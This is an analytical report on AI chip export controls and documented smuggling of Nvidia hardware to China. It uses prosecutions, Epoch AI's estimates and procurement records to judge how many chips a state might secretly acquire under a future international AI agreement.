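# What commercial AI chip smuggling reveals about how many chips a state could procure in secret

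## AI chips, export controls and the question of a secret state buyer

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running large AI models. Most AI chips used outside China come from the American company Nvidia, whose successive chips include the A100, H100, H200 and B200. The United States has restricted sales of such chips to China since October 2022, and a smuggling trade has grown up to evade the restrictions. Nearly all known smugglers worked for profit. But if governments ever agreed to limit AI development, one of them might try to buy chips for a secret program, and the smuggling cases are the closest thing to evidence of how many it could get.

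### From the designer to the data center

An AI chip multiplies large grids of numbers very fast, and training or running a model consists mostly of that. One chip has too little memory and speed for a large model, so manufacturers sell the chips in servers. A typical server is a metal box with eight AI chips, two ordinary processors, and fast links that let the eight chips work on the same problem. With Nvidia's H100 chips, it draws up to about ten kilowatts. To train the largest models, developers connect thousands of these servers in a data center. Nvidia's newest product, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a rack of 72 chips that works as one machine.

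The hardware is expensive for its size. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a smuggling estimate from the computing-hardware research group Epoch AI, values one batch of about 5,600 H100s at $140 million before any black-market markup. That comes to $25,000 a chip, or $200,000 for the eight in a server.

Nvidia designs its chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the processors and joins them to stacks of fast memory, much of it from South Korea. Companies such as Supermicro, Dell and Asus then build the servers. The largest cloud companies order in bulk directly from the makers. Smaller buyers go through distributors and resellers, and a server may be sold more than once before anyone uses it. Many users own no chips and instead rent computing power from cloud companies over the internet.

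Nvidia reported $107.6 billion of data-center revenue for the three months to October 25, 2026. *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026), a summary of the company's securities filing, attributes $60.1 billion of that to "hyperscale", the giant cloud companies, and $47.5 billion to smaller AI clouds, industry and other enterprises. Close to half of the revenue therefore comes from a large and varied group of customers, among whom an unfamiliar name on an order would not stand out. Diversion, the redirection of chips from a declared buyer or country to a forbidden one, happens as the chips change hands between server makers, resellers and their customers. Nvidia may know the server maker well but know very little about the reseller's customer.

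Chip models differ so much in speed that a count of chips can mislead, so analysts convert counts to H100-equivalents (H100e), units of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI bases the conversion on how many 8-bit arithmetic operations a chip performs per second. Nvidia rates the A100 at 624 trillion and the H100 at 1,979 trillion, so one A100 counts as 624 ÷ 1,979, or about 0.315 H100e. A shipment of 400 A100s is therefore 400 × 0.315 = 126 H100e, the figure Epoch AI gives for one such case. Epoch AI's figures imply about 2.5 H100e for each B200, so a server with eight B200s counts as 20. The unit leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, so an H200, which has more memory than an H100 but the same arithmetic speed, still counts as one.

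### The export rules, 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export rules. The rules also cover foreign goods produced with American technology, software or equipment, such as chips made in Taiwan.

On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed license requirements on advanced computing chips, computers that contain them and some of the equipment for making them. The rule covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. BIS's follow-up rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), restates the purpose, which is to keep China from using such chips, and AI models trained on them, to develop weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems. It also defends the speed of the first rule, arguing that six months' notice would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

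Nvidia released the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market after the 2022 limits took effect. According to Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), it met those limits by cutting the speed of the links between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. In October 2023, BIS closed that gap by basing the limits on a chip's total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly its speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles, and on how densely the chip packs that performance. BIS also extended the license requirement to more countries, and to firms anywhere whose parent company is headquartered in China.

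Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20, which was slow at arithmetic but had fast memory. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, or about 220,000 H100e by Epoch AI's count. Then, on April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that the H20 too would need a license. Nvidia (2025) told investors that officials had cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The company took a $5.5 billion charge (Nellis and Freifeld, *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*). That summer the US government reversed itself and approved H20 sales in return for 15 percent of the proceeds. The Chinese government then raised security objections to the chip and restricted its import.

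In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on January 15, 2026. BIS now reviews applications case by case, instead of presuming denial, for chips below 21,000 TPP and a set memory speed. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of those to American users, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the recipient must screen its own customers. Because the chips enter the United States for testing on their way from Taiwan, they incur a 25 percent import tariff. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that the policy would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million H200s.

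In July, a Commerce Department official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, as Quaggin reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, under import licenses that Beijing granted one at a time. The United States was understood to allow each company as many as 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

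Until November 2026, a Chinese company could lawfully rent advanced AI chips that it could not lawfully buy. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes a Shanghai start-up, INF Tech, that used about 2,300 Blackwell chips (the B200's generation) in an Indonesian data center, and a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese provider. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, targets such arrangements. A supplier now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Recommendation systems of online retailers and social media companies are exempt.

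The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Tencent's 15,000 B200s would total about fifty times the threshold. The rule also requires a license for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, on the ground that diversion from these countries is unusually likely. It exempts American-owned buyers there if the exporter reports the sales.

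As of early December 2026, BIS still presumes denial of licenses for the B200 and newer chips. The H200 remains eligible for a license, but *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped those sales, and the company's forecast for the current quarter assumes no revenue from data-center chips in China. Foreign data centers that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have until mid-February to obtain a license. The details could still change, since BIS is taking comments until January 19 and China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures, according to *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (EconoTimes, 2026).

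### Why an agreement would depend on counting chips

Export controls are meant to keep chips away from particular countries. In an international agreement to limit AI development, each party would instead promise to limit itself, for instance by training no model above a certain size, and would want some assurance that the others were doing the same. No such agreement is in force. Searching for forbidden software would do little to verify one, because code and trained models are files that anyone can copy and hide on a disk. Chips would be much easier to monitor, because few companies can make them, they can't be copied, and the number needed for a leading model fills large buildings and draws many megawatts of power.

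The count is simple in principle. Manufacturers' records show how many chips were made, the parties declare where theirs are, and inspectors visit to check. The number of chips unaccounted for is the number made minus those declared or scrapped. The scheme depends on keeping that remainder small, because even perfect monitoring of declared data centers would not reveal an undeclared one that inspectors did not suspect.

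An inventory of the world's AI chips could miss a small percentage and still leave a large number unexplained. Epoch AI's median estimate of all smuggling to China through 2025 is 660,000 H100e, which it puts at roughly 3 percent of the world's stock and compares to the holdings of xAI, a leading American developer, at the time. That implies a world stock of some 22 million H100e, so an inventory that missed 1 percent would have left 220,000 unexplained, a third of what xAI had. It is less clear how many unexplained chips would be too many. Tan judges that INF Tech's 2,300 rented chips were enough to adapt an existing frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. A remainder of a few thousand chips would therefore probably be tolerable, at least if the agreement covered only training.

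A government that signed such an agreement might run a covert program (an AI project hidden from the other parties) for several reasons. It might never have intended to comply, or it might intend to comply but suspect the others of cheating and want insurance. A hidden stock of chips would also give it a head start if the agreement broke down.

For any of these purposes, a state would need chips that the other parties did not know about, so the ones it already operated openly would not do. Rented chips would not easily work either. Tang and Tran point out that cloud providers meter their customers' use for billing and can cut them off. A state with its own chip industry might conceal part of the output, which is a separate problem from procurement. Otherwise it would have to buy chips, and it would do well to buy them early. BIS worried about what Chinese buyers could stockpile with six months'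 warning of an export rule. A treaty would probably take longer than that to negotiate, and all the negotiating parties would know it was coming.

### The question

The evidence on secret chip purchases comes from profit-seeking firms and brokers that evaded one country's export law. The worry is about a government evading a treaty, and it is not obvious that we can learn much about that from commercial smuggling.

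Selling export-controlled chips is not illegal inside China, Epoch AI notes, and sellers could look for customers fairly openly once a smuggled server had arrived. A government that bought chips in breach of a treaty, by contrast, would have to keep them hidden for as long as its program ran. Chinese companies' demand for smuggled chips has also depended on what they could buy legally, whereas a covert program would want chips regardless. Washington and Beijing have both repeatedly changed what those companies can buy. An H200 sent to China without a license in 2025 was contraband. From January 2026 the same model could qualify for a license, and by November of that year Nvidia had stopped selling it there.

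The question is what the number of chips businesses have smuggled implies about the number a government could buy in secret if it chose what to order, paid for it and controlled who received the chips. Four advantages are said to set a government apart from commercial smugglers. Its intelligence services routinely recruit agents and maintain false identities. Its state-owned front companies do real business but can also place orders for a hidden owner. Diplomatic cover legally protects its embassies, their staff and some of their shipments from search. It can also tolerate high prices because it does not need to make a profit on the chips.

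## What the smuggling record contains and how totals are estimated

Nearly all public evidence of AI chip smuggling comes from prosecutors, most of them American, and from reporters who have interviewed sellers in China. It ranges from six chips that a college student handled to an alleged $2.5 billion of servers, and courts have yet to rule on most of it. To estimate a total, analysts have to guess how much smuggling has gone undiscovered. Their 90 percent intervals for all smuggling to China through 2025 run from about 200,000 to 1.6 million H100e.

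### The main cases

The largest prosecution concerns servers made by Supermicro. In March 2026, prosecutors in Manhattan charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker, with conspiring to divert servers to China. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang directed executives of an unnamed Southeast Asian firm to order servers as if for the firm's own use. The firm bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025, and a logistics company repackaged the servers for shipment to China. The indictment gives a definite figure for only some of these shipments, alleging that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

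Epoch AI converts the $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips (141,000 H100e), half of them B200s. At that average price of roughly $31,000 a chip, $510 million would have bought about 16,000. If the allegation is true, a commercial scheme moved that many chips in about three weeks, seven times the number INF Tech was renting in Indonesia.

The scheme also allegedly used non-working replica servers to get past physical inspections. In August 2025, Supermicro's compliance staff counted 2,107 servers in the Southeast Asian firm's stock, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. Prosecutors say the inspectors were looking at replicas and the real servers had already left for China. The defendants allegedly set up some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection that December.

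On October 8, 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty, that Chang has not appeared in court and that Sun will be sentenced in September 2027. Supermicro is not a defendant, and it denies that its current senior leaders knew of the scheme. Sun's plea leaves little doubt that there was a conspiracy, but it does not establish how much of the $2.5 billion reached China.

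A smaller case from Texas shows more clearly the difference between what smugglers buy and what they deliver. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Over about seven months, they and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. More than $50 million was wired from China to fund the purchases. Epoch AI lists only 1,776 chips for the case, the number that the plea deal indicates reached China. At $25,000 each, those chips would be worth $44 million, a little over a quarter of the $160 million. In the wider investigation, the authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash and charged two other men, who had not been convicted when the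 department announced the case.

On October 1, 2026, the FBI arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California firm, on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China. *US arrests man over alleged smuggling* (CNA, 2026) names the firm as Earthmade Computer and dates the exports to 2023 and 2024. If every chip was an H100 bought for $25,000, the servers held about 12,000 of them. In *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (US Department of Justice, 2026), an FBI official alleges that Lui sold the equipment to the Chinese government, but neither this claim nor the smuggling charges have been tested at trial.

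On August 24, 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, including one from Nvidia and two from Supermicro, over servers with B300 chips, a model newer than the B200, according to AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). (Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) reports eight.) Seventy-four servers allegedly reached China, 50 of them through Indonesia, while another 56 never left Taiwan. At eight chips per server, the 74 servers would hold 592 chips, or about 1,500 H100e if a B300 counts the same as a B200. Under the export rules, company staff must check a customer's premises when it buys more than eight such servers. The prosecutors describe an Nvidia manager as the "key figure" who authorized the release of the chips, and they want a five-year sentence for him and three others. As in the Supermicro case, the accused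 include employees of the sellers, so commercial smugglers apparently found inside help without needing an intelligence service.

Epoch AI compiled its list of cases in April 2026, before the Earthmade and Taiwan indictments. The list contains allegations from prosecutors and journalists about 2024 and 2025, and leaves out attempts known to have failed.

| Case in Epoch AI's list | Chips | H100e |
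|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Li Ming | 5,600 | 5,600 |
| "Mike", a broker | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| "William", a broker | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Leslie Zhou | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 |
| ALX Solutions | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Janford Realtor, a Shenzhen merchant and a college student | 466 | 147 |
| Total, as Epoch AI gives it | 157,000 | 282,000 |

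About 90 percent of the total comes from Supermicro and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose data centers reportedly hold fewer chips than it imported. The others on the list together account for about 30,000 H100e. The evidence for large-scale smuggling therefore depends heavily on two allegations, one of which comes from news reports and has not led to an indictment.

### From alleged chips to a total: the diversion side

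Epoch AI makes two estimates of how many chips reached China. One starts with chips that left the legal supply chain outside China, and the other with sellers inside China. Each is a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for every uncertain input, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The median is the middle result, and the 90 percent interval is the range that contains the central 90 percent of results.

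The diversion side starts from the 282,000 H100e in the table. The most important unknown is the detection rate, the share of all smuggled chips that investigators or journalists eventually find out about. If they find a quarter of them, the true total is four times what they have found:

282,000 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 1.1 million H100e.

Epoch AI uses a median detection rate of about 25 percent, yet its median for the diversion side is only 530,000 because it does not take the 282,000 at face value. To account for false or exaggerated reports, it assumes that a median of 80 percent of what is reported is accurate, with a 90 percent interval of 61 to 94 percent. It also treats each case as uncertain. For Supermicro, it assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of servers went to China. The lower limit comes from the indictment, which says that "most of the servers" the firm ordered for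 the defendants went there. For Megaspeed, where there is no indictment, it allows for anywhere from zero to 50,000 diverted chips.

A rough calculation accounts for most of the gap. The midpoints of the Supermicro and Megaspeed ranges are about 106,000 and 55,000 H100e, and adding 30,000 from the smaller cases gives 191,000. Taking 80 percent of this leaves 153,000, and dividing by 0.25 gives about 610,000. The remaining difference from 530,000 presumably comes from discounts on the smaller cases and from the shapes of the distributions, since medians do not combine as simply as single numbers. A total of 530,000 at a detection rate of 25 percent implies that about 132,000 detected chips (in H100e) really arrived, a little under half of those alleged.

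Epoch AI's main text gives a detection rate of 10 to 80 percent, with a median of 25, but a note gives 10 to 60 percent, with a median of 24.5. The difference hardly affects the middle of the estimate, but it does change the low end. If 132,000 H100e were 60 percent of the total, the total would be 220,000, and if they were 80 percent, it would be 165,000. A rate of 10 percent would make it 1.3 million. Epoch AI's published interval for the diversion side is 180,000 to 1.6 million.

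Nobody knows how many smuggled chips went undetected, so Epoch AI based its 25 percent detection rate on research on tax evasion, about 25 percent of which comes to light, and corporate fraud, where the figure is 33 percent. It sets the rate higher than for some other illicit trades because investigators who identify a repeat offender can learn much about that offender's earlier shipments, even if they intercepted none of them.

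That is reasonable, but it makes the estimate sensitive to luck. If nobody had exposed the Supermicro scheme, the list would have come to 141,000 H100e, and the same method with the same detection rate would have produced a total about half as large, even though just as many chips would have reached China. The estimate may also be too high because large orders attract attention. One broker's $120 million order triggered a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia, although the order still went through. If large schemes are more likely to come to light than small ones, then undiscovered smuggling consists mostly of small schemes, and multiplying two giant cases by four overstates the undiscovered amount.

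The Earthmade case offers a small check on this estimate. Its alleged exports took place in 2023 and 2024, but they were missing from Epoch AI's list because no one had made them public. They should not be added to the 660,000, because that figure already uses a detection rate to allow for undetected smuggling, which would include these exports if the allegation holds up.

### The resale side and the blend

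The estimate from inside China multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. Selling the chips there is legal, so reporters could find sellers and talk to them. Epoch AI draws on reporting by the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times. In a July 2024 investigation, Journal reporters found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25. In a report the following month, Times reporters found nearly 100 shops and spoke to 11. One vendor told the Times that companies bought 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order for 2,000.

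From this, Epoch AI estimates that there were 38 to 150 vendors in 2024, with 90 percent confidence, and that each sold 204 to 12,000 chips a year, with 95 percent confidence. The geometric mean is a sensible midpoint for ranges this wide, and it gives about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips per vendor, or 120,000 chips in total. Epoch AI assumes that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through the market and scales up the total to include the rest, which raises it to about 146,000.

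Epoch AI's simulation also applies a shared shock to vendors' sales, because most vendors sell more in a good year for smuggling, and adds individual variation because vendors differ. For 2025, when there was less reporting, it widens the range for the number of vendors to between 20 and 200. It also allows for much larger vendors between April and July of that year, when the United States was blocking the H20. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of AI chips entered China in those months. One seller, Gate of the Era, accounted for nearly $400 million of that. Epoch AI estimates that the $1 billion corresponds to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e.

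The resale side gives a median of about 700,000 H100e through 2025, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combines the two sides by taking a weighted average of a draw from each, with more weight on diversion because it rests on cases with definite quantities. This produces the median of 660,000 and the interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The blended estimate is nearer to 700,000 than to 530,000, even though the lower estimate has more weight, because both distributions have a long tail of very high totals. Their averages therefore lie well above their medians, and averaging a draw from each pulls the result up toward those averages. Averaging also makes extreme results rarer, because both draws would have to be extreme at once, so the blended interval starts at 290,000, higher than the low end of either estimate's interval. Epoch AI acknowledges both effects.

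The narrowing is harder to justify than the shift. Averaging cancels errors only to the extent that they are independent, and the two sides share some of their evidence. Leslie Zhou and the brokers called Mike and William appear on both. Each simulation could instead use one side, chosen at random. The median would barely change, falling between 530,000 and 700,000. The lower end of the interval would fall between 180,000 and 230,000, and the upper end between 1.6 and 2.3 million. This wider interval seems to describe the uncertainty more fairly, since there is no way to tell which side is closer to the truth.

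Epoch AI also calls it "almost certain" that more than 300,000 H100e reached China. "Very likely" would be more accurate, because Epoch's own interval implies about a one-in-twenty chance that the total was below 290,000, and the diversion-side estimate alone implies a higher chance.

### Other estimates

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. It models two routes. In the first, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in third countries and pass them on. In the second, real cloud providers serve as front companies, buying large lots from the manufacturers and re-exporting a portion. The Supermicro and Megaspeed allegations, which surfaced later, look much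 more like the cloud-provider route.

As a cross-check, the CNAS analysts searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for export-controlled chips. The advertised stock implied around 100,000 H100s as of December 2024. The analysts call these data patchy and probably unreliable, and sellers might well list chips they only hope to obtain.

In ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, the analyst Aqib Zakaria extends the CNAS estimate into 2025. The three estimates below are converted to H100e, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

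| Estimate (H100e) | 2024 | 2025 | Total through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | | |
| ChinaTalk | | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates differ more in computing capacity than in number of chips, mainly because they assume that smugglers sold different models. Epoch AI estimates that 280,000 chips were smuggled in 2025, and ChinaTalk estimates 216,000. But Epoch AI assumes that about half of the 2025 chips were B200s or B300s, each equivalent to about two and a half H100s. That assumption also explains why, in Epoch AI's estimates, smuggled computing capacity tripled from 2024 to 2025 while the number of chips rose by only two thirds. With newer chips, anyone trying to hide hardware has fewer to move for the same capacity.

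The three estimates are not independent, so their similarity is not strong evidence that they are accurate. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took its ranges for vendors and volumes in 2024 from CNAS. The diversion side of Epoch AI's estimate is the only substantial part that does not come from the CNAS model, and it gives a somewhat lower median than the resale side. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, ChinaTalk expects its figures for China's total computing capacity to be right within an order of magnitude but not much better, and gives the opacity of smuggling as one of the two main reasons.

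Erich Grunewald, one of the analysts behind the CNAS estimate, forecast that China would acquire the equivalent of about 320,000 B300s in 2026. He expected about 60 percent of this to come from legally imported H200s, 25 percent from Huawei's Ascend chips, and the remaining 15 percent from smuggled chips and Ascends made illegally abroad. Smuggling would then amount to at most 48,000 B300-equivalents, or roughly 120,000 H100e, a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate for 2025. The reasoning is plausible, since buyers who can import H200s legally have less need of smugglers. But most of the legal imports did not arrive, so demand for smuggled chips may have been higher than he expected, though prosecutors were also breaking up several of the larger suppliers.

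### What the record leaves out

Reporters can find dealers in smuggled chips because dealers have to seek customers, but a company that arranges its own shipments has no need to advertise and is harder to detect. Epoch AI allows for this by assuming that between 57 and 96 percent of smuggled chips pass through vendors and brokers. It thinks the share is high partly because every known case of diversion involved middlemen. This is weak evidence, because cases with middlemen are the easiest to discover and would probably dominate the known cases even if many buyers did without them. Still, the error would be modest within Epoch AI's range. Even if only 57 percent of the chips passed through middlemen, the total would be about 1.75 times the number that did.

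There are hints of smuggling that bypasses the market. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relays a report, from unnamed sources, that the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek relied on Blackwell chips first installed in data centers abroad. After the chips passed inspection there, the equipment was allegedly dismantled and shipped to China. Epoch AI's list has no entry for DeepSeek, although some of DeepSeek's chips could have come from schemes on the list. C4ADS (2026), a research organization that investigates illicit networks, identifies direct acquisition by universities and research institutions as one of three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users. C4ADS worked partly from Chinese government records, but a secret program would presumably keep its purchases out of any records that outsiders could read.

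Governments also withhold some of what they know. Epoch AI notes that US authorities put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the Southeast Asian firm long before the indictment revealed why, and the Justice Department announced the Hao Global pleas about two months after Hsu entered them. Those delays ended because prosecutors wanted convictions. An intelligence service that traced a shipment to a military laboratory might prefer to keep watching or to protect its source, and the public would then never learn of the case. The number of such cases is unknown. In 2025 CNAS was still urging the US government to make export enforcement a top priority for intelligence collection, which suggests that it had not been one.

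Epoch AI's list omits both chips that nobody noticed and chips that a foreign intelligence service noticed but did not disclose. The difference matters for a treaty because only the unnoticed chips are hidden from the other parties. The public detection rate is therefore lower than the rate at which governments detect smuggled chips, by an unknown amount.

### How the detection rate would change for a state buyer

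On the receiving end, 25 percent looks too high for a government buying chips for itself, because the mechanisms that expose tax evasion and corporate fraud would not work well against it. Tax authorities can demand a taxpayer's records and compare them with what banks and employers report, and investors and lenders who lose money to corporate fraud have every reason to complain. But no outside auditor can demand a government's books, the purchase cheats nobody inside the country, and the government's own police would be protecting it. The government would also not need a resale market, where reporters found much of the existing evidence.

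The analogy between commercial smuggling and state procurement is stronger on the selling side. The chips would still come from a handful of manufacturers, through resellers with invoices, compliance departments and employees who might talk. Foreign prosecutors could pursue the people involved in the sales whoever the final customer was. As far as the public record shows, all the schemes in the indictments were uncovered outside China, and a state's suppliers would face the same risk.

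Even if the rate were the same for a state, exposure would affect it differently. The smuggling industry can lose a quarter of its volume to exposure and carry on because other brokers keep trading. A state that has promised not to buy chips has to worry about any one scheme that leads back to it. If it ran ten separate schemes, each with a 25 percent chance of eventually being discovered, the chance that all ten stayed hidden would be 0.75 to the tenth power, or about 6 percent. With a 10 percent chance of discovery for each, it would be 35 percent. A single large scheme would avoid the added risk from running several, but its discovery could reveal every chip, and large orders attract more scrutiny.

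Exposing a smuggling scheme does not always expose the buyer, though. The Justice Department's announcement of the Supermicro case describes the servers' route in detail but identifies the recipients only as customers in China. An FBI official did name the Chinese government as the buyer in the Earthmade case, where the allegations took about two years to surface. A covert program might survive several discoveries like Supermicro and be undone by one like Earthmade, but by then it could have been using the chips for two years.

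## How far the Chinese state is already part of the record

Estimates of commercial smuggling are a sound baseline for estimating what a state could procure only if the smugglers had no state help. Otherwise, adding a state's advantages to the smugglers' volumes counts some of those advantages twice. In November 2026, the New York Times reported that Chinese intelligence had spent at least two years helping companies get AI chips. It also reported that billions of dollars in Chinese state funding had passed through companies linked to the former head of Megaspeed, the second-largest case in Epoch AI's list.

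### Four kinds of state involvement

For every smuggled chip, someone places an order with a seller abroad, someone pays, someone risks prosecution and someone uses the chip. A government could fill all, some or none of these roles.

| Type of smuggling | Who places the order | Who pays | Who bears the risk | Who uses the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | A private firm or broker | The smuggler's customers | The smuggler, at home and abroad | Any customer |
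| State-tolerated | A private firm or broker | The smuggler's customers | The smuggler, but only abroad | Any customer |
| State-supported | A private firm or broker | Customers, sometimes with state money | The smuggler, with help from the state | Any customer, perhaps a favored one |
| State-directed | A government, through agents or front companies | The government | The agents, and the government if exposed | Whoever the government chooses |

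The smuggling alleged in one American prosecution was clearly for private profit, because the accused was looking for clients and an agent buying for a government would already have had one. In March 2024, a New York marketing executive allegedly texted his business partner a draft pitch for new clients, seeking people willing to help move Nvidia chips to China. He called the business "lucrative", according to Fortune (2026).

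Whether such a scheme is independent or state-tolerated depends only on what the receiving government knows and whether it would act. Smugglers face little risk inside China because selling export-controlled chips is legal there. Reporters found dozens of dealers, and the Chinese authorities could surely have found them too. The resale trade inside China is therefore state-tolerated almost by definition, although Chinese officials may know nothing about a particular scheme abroad.

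A private broker who supplies a military university is harder to classify. The state pays for the chips and uses them, but a private firm obtains them and takes the legal risk. The classification depends on how early the university became involved. If the broker already had the chips, or could get them from an importer, the university was one more customer of a private trade. If the university commissioned the import, specified the chips and paid in advance, it was directing procurement, even if on a small scale. Contract notices rarely show which of these happened, because they list the Chinese supplier but not the company that first bought the chips abroad.

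A founder might set up a cloud company abroad without knowing that an intelligence service funds it through the investors. The founder would place the orders and face any charges. The founder's ignorance may matter to a court, but it does not change the type of smuggling. The smuggling is state-supported if the service supplies only capital, and state-directed if the service also decides, through the investors, which chips the company buys and who receives them.

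There is some reason to take this possibility seriously. Alex Joske, who studies Chinese intelligence at the consultancy Garnaut Global, told the New York Times that China's intelligence ministry is comfortable using people as sources without telling them whom they work for, according to a summary by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı. But Joske was talking about sources of information. Getting an unwitting founder to spend billions of dollars on the right hardware and send it to the right place would take much closer control.

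### What universities and the military have bought

Chinese public bodies publish many of their tenders and contract awards, and several groups of researchers have searched these for Nvidia chips. The largest search is by WireScreen, a company that analyzes Chinese business records. Its report, *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello 2026), examined more than 3,800 procurement records of the government and the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military. It traced a network of 374 companies that extended from military units, defense universities and state-owned enterprises to shell companies and commercial middlemen. Military buyers relied increasingly on such middlemen and on companies that rent out computing power.

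In about 500 of the 3,800 records, military units were trying to get Nvidia hardware, according to Tom's Hardware, a technology news site. The units came from nearly every branch of the military and included some that work on simulated nuclear explosions, war games and cyberattacks.

These figures are better evidence of what the military wanted than of what it received, because a tender is only a request. The records begin in 2019, about three years before the United States restricted the A100, so some of the purchases were lawful at the time. The 500 requests could also amount to few chips. If each had been for one server with eight A100s, and every supplier had delivered, the total would have been 4,000 chips, or about 1,300 H100e, over seven years. Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling to China is about 500 times that.

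C4ADS looked at a shorter period but counted chips. It found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, in contracts dated from July 1, 2025 to January 15, 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defense industry. The chips were often buried in large orders for many different products, and the sellers were often regional resellers with no established license to sell Nvidia hardware.

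C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* describes a contract for four A100s that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-owned institute, awarded to a subsidiary of Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-linked conglomerate. The subsidiary was not an authorized Nvidia distributor. State-linked organizations were on both sides of this final sale, but the example does not show who brought the chips into the country. Weaker examples include a tender for two A800s that the buyer had not yet awarded and a case involving networking equipment.

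C4ADS also used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, which would buy about 540 chips at $25,000 each. That is about eleven chips per shipment, slightly more than one server holds. The shipments are evidence of diversion but don't show who wanted the chips. C4ADS considers its totals almost certainly too low because it counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the available documents.

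Reporters published further examples in November 2026, many of them about buyers on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of organizations that exporters may not supply without a license. The department usually denies these licenses. According to a CNN investigation quoted in Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026), at least six listed Chinese universities reported buying restricted Nvidia chips in recent years, including two with military ties that reported buying them within the past few months.

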